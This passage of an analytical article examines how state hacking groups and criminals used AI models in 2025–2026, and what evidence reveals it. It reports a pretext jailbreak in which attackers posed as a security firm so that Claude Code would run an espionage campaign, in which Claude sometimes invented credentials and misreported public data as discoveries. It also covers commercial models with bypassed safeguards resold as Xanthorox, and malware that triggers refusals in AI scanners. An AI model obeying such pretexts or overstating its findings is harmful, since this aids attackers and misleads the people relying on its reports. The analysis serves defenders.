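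Palo Alto Networks found emojis in a backdoor it calls LampoRAT and considered them a strong sign of AI-written code. Its researchers said that malware authors usually stick to plain characters, which display on any system and don't make the program easier to recognise. Language models often add friendly symbols when someone asks for a command-line tool or a Telegram bot.

The two findings are almost certainly about the same program. LampoRAT is also written in Rust and uses the same Telegram bot, and Palo Alto Networks refers its readers to Group-IB for an overview of what the program does. So both companies interpreted the same emojis, and Group-IB relied in part on Google's account of MuddyWater using Gemini to write malware.

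The emojis are fairly weak evidence of AI help by themselves. Human programmers also put emojis in Telegram bots, and a MuddyWater programmer could have copied code from a hobby project. Google's account makes AI help the more likely explanation, but if we rely on that account to interpret the emojis, they can't do much to confirm it. They also appear in a few messages in one part of the program, and they don't identify the model.

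The bot's logs contain emojis from 6 October 2025, a month before Google's report, so the hackers were using this sort of code before they could have read about their mistake. It is hard to tell whether they stopped asking chatbots for help afterwards, because the emojis in the January version may be left over from the earlier version.

Group-IB also thought AI had very likely made a decoy website on one of the command servers. The site advertised a marketing agency, but its buttons led nowhere. This judgement also rests on appearance, and a person in a hurry could have made a very similar page.

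### What else the group left exposed

MuddyWater's Telegram bot revealed far more than its emojis did. A program controls a Telegram bot with a token, a long password that identifies the bot to Telegram. MuddyWater had hard-coded the token in LampoRAT, just as it had hard-coded the domain and key in the script it gave Gemini. Palo Alto Networks found the token and used it to look up the bot's profile.

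Group-IB read the commands that had passed through the bot, including some from October 2025. The operators checked which user's account they had reached, explored the network and asked for a list of its administrators. They also tried to upload a file. Group-IB recognised its name from earlier MuddyWater campaigns, in which a file with that name had held passwords stolen from browsers.

The hackers had tested the backdoor on what seem to be their own computers. On 28 January, someone with the username Jacob ran it from the folder where the group had apparently compiled it. Less than three hours later, a user called DontAsk ran another test. DontAsk was also the named author of the phishing documents, and Jacob appears in earlier MuddyWater malware. Usernames are easy to fake, but these link the documents, the new backdoor and the old malware, so they are much more useful for attribution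 than the emojis.

One of the group's command servers also had an open directory, a folder whose contents anyone could list and download. It contained remote-control software and hacking tools, some of which researchers had seen in the group's earlier open directories. Group-IB also obtained the command server's source code and a history of the commands the operators had typed while setting it up.

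The command history looks like a person typed it. The operator starts the server program, installs a missing Python library and tries again, then repeats this for four more libraries. At one point the operator tries to type "tmux", a program for managing terminal windows, with the keyboard set to Persian, and gets four Persian letters. Such a slip would be an odd thing to plant among dozens of dull commands in a file that outsiders weren't supposed to see, though a careful impostor could have done it.

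The recovered server was written in Python, like the one MuddyWater had been developing with Gemini's help. It kept a database of infected machines and could send them AnyDesk, a commercial remote-control program, adding random data to each copy so that no two files had the same fingerprint. The code listed five commands, but only the one that sent AnyDesk worked.

The server's code does not closely match the script MuddyWater had shown Gemini. Google described a script that decrypted requests, transferred files and ran commands. Group-IB did not mention encrypted requests or a built-in key in the code, and the operators set up this server in February 2026, about three months after Google's report. The code could be a later program related to the script, but Group-IB did not connect the two, and nobody else seems to have done so publicly.

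MuddyWater had been running two lines of malware, Phoenix and UDPGangster, with separate phishing documents. Palo Alto Networks found that the macros in both used the same key to unpack the malware and saved it under the same file name, and concluded that one team had developed both.

Different teams can use the same code, though. By November 2026, another Iran-aligned group, Volant Manticore, was using a reworked MuddyWater framework against targets in Cyprus and Saudi Arabia, according to The Hacker News' *Iran-Aligned Volant Manticore Uses IPFS-Based KuboShell Backdoor in Espionage Campaigns* (2026).

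### From asking for code to delegating attacks

MuddyWater used Gemini as a programming assistant. Eight days after Google's report, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), about a group that had used Claude for much more. Anthropic had noticed the group in mid-September and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The hackers had used Claude Code, a programming tool, against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them.

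The hackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company and testing defences, a pretext similar to MuddyWater's student story. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers still had to check its results.

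Google was more cautious in its next report, in February 2026, saying it had not yet seen state hackers or influence operations achieve "breakthrough capabilities". It had found a tool advertised as creating autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out a series of steps with little human direction), but had no evidence that anyone was using such capabilities in real attacks. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's case. The most likely explanation is that Google was describing only what it had seen itself, and that an AI company is best placed to see the misuse of its own models.

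Most of the cases Google described in February resembled those from November. The North Korean group UNC2970, which poses as corporate recruiters, asked Gemini about jobs and salaries at defence and security companies. APT31, a Chinese state group, came closer to automation than the others. It claimed to be a security researcher trying out Hexstrike, software that lets a model operate hacking tools, and directed Gemini to analyse the results of tests against specific American targets.

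In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed a hacker had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. An attacker with a valid username and password could use this one to skip the second login step of a popular tool for managing computer systems. Criminals had planned to use it against many victims at once. Google alerted the tool's developers and thought it might have stopped the attack before it began.

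Google's evidence was stylistic, like the emojis in CHAR, but stronger. The exploit had a tidy textbook layout and many explanatory notes, which a conscientious programmer might also write, but it also gave the flaw a made-up severity score. A person has little reason to invent an official-looking score for a flaw that nobody has reported, while a language model can easily do so by imitating its training documents. Google did not think the model was Gemini.

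State hackers were automating more of their work too. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. A suspected Chinese group used AI agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian security platform. The agents could switch between scanning tools based on what they found. Three months earlier, Google had written that it had no evidence of such capabilities in real use.

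The main case in Google's September report was again a criminal one. CyberInsider described how an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud servers and used AI agents to steal login details from others. The operation took less than six hours to plan, build and run, and it collected thousands of credentials. The agents managed the scans and dealt with errors themselves. Google's researchers thought the speed and independence were new, but not the hacking techniques. They had not seen anyone use AI to find and exploit unknown flaws in real targets without human involvement at any stage. A Chinese-linked group had tried to build its own hacking agent but had not completed it.

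John Hultquist of GTIG summed up the position in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. If he is right, we learn little about how dangerous a group is from the fact that it uses AI. It is more useful to know which tasks the group gives to AI and whether the results work.

The criminal group TeamPCP put text about biological or nuclear weapons into malicious code, hoping that AI-based security scanners would refuse to read the file, according to Ynetnews' *Google: Iran expanding AI use in cyberattacks and influence operations*. Refusals meant to protect the public could therefore let malware through. Scanners can avoid this by treating a refusal as a warning instead of a clean result.

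Google titled its report of 16 November 2026 *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. The threshold is what Google calls Stage 5, where AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one person still involved, according to *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (Mancini, 2026). Google also said that attackers' systems were studying software updates, working out which flaws the updates fixed and building attacks "all without human involvement". Both statements can be true if a person sets up the system and chooses its purpose, and the system then works alone.

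Hultquist said the attacks exploited unfixed problems much faster and on a larger scale, without depending on groundbreaking methods. That fits what Google had said in September, since a system that learns about a flaw from an update does not have to discover it. Google was advertising its own AI defence product alongside the report, so it had a commercial reason to announce a new era. But the FBI also warned in December that hackers were using AI agents to automate attacks on governments, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government*, 2026).

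### Iran's use of AI in 2026

Iranian groups used AI heavily in 2026, but Chinese groups and criminals carried out the most autonomous attacks that Google and Anthropic described. In February Google wrote that the Iranian group APT42 had given Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that might get the target to respond. APT42 also used Gemini to debug code, write hacking tools and research ways to exploit software.

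In July, Google renamed many groups in its *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026). APT42 became CALANQUE ION and MuddyWater became MUDDY ION. By September, according to Ynetnews, APT42 was using AI models to help develop the infrastructure for its attacks. It was also experimenting with reverse-engineering software licensing systems, in the hope of getting round companies' defences. Ynetnews did not report that any of this had worked.

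Iranian influence operations had also become more elaborate. Their operators asked language models to write detailed instructions for image generators, including lighting and skin texture, to create convincing photographs of people who don't exist. They also told models to write as energy-market analysts or experts in psychological warfare. This probably makes fake accounts harder to spot, but better pictures aren't evidence that more people believed the propaganda.

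Recorded Future reached a similar conclusion about Iran's part in the 2026 war, judging in July that AI had mostly sped up methods Iran was already using. The December reports that CyberAv3ngers now runs its own AI tools go beyond that, but the change is mainly in how the group works. Having the tools does not mean it can attack industrial equipment it could not attack before, so the reports don't overturn Recorded Future's judgement.

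### Will AI companies keep seeing attackers?

Google could see MuddyWater's script because Gemini is a hosted model, but some attackers now hide who is behind their accounts or run open models themselves.

Hackers who use agents on hosted models, however, reveal more to the company that runs the model, because they delegate more of the attack to it. MuddyWater gave Google a script, from which investigators could learn about one server. The Chinese group that used Claude showed Anthropic its targets, its methods and much of what it found, because Claude was doing the work. Hackers who want the strongest models may accept that risk, especially if they expect to finish before anyone notices. An attack that takes six hours leaves the company very little time to respond.

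Hackers may also be more visible to AI companies than they think. In February Google described Xanthorox, a service that criminals sell as an independent AI model. It actually relied on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed, so its customers' requests could still reach the companies they were presumably trying to avoid.

People outside AI companies can also detect hackers' use of AI. Google identified the AI-built zero-day exploit from the exploit itself, without evidence from Gemini. The security company Bitdefender concluded that suspected Chinese hackers had used AI to develop malware for spying on Central Asian governments, as Greig (2026) reported in *China's 'SilkParasite' espionage operation targeting Central Asia with AI-assisted malware*. Google also found an exposed command server running an AI reconnaissance system that, according to CyberInsider, could organise more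 than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets.

Evidence of this kind rarely shows what the hackers asked the model to do. It also depends on the hackers being careless, as MuddyWater has been fairly consistently. More careful groups may already be missing from the AI companies' reports. A future drop in the number of state hackers those companies report could mean either that fewer are using AI or that more have learned to avoid detection.
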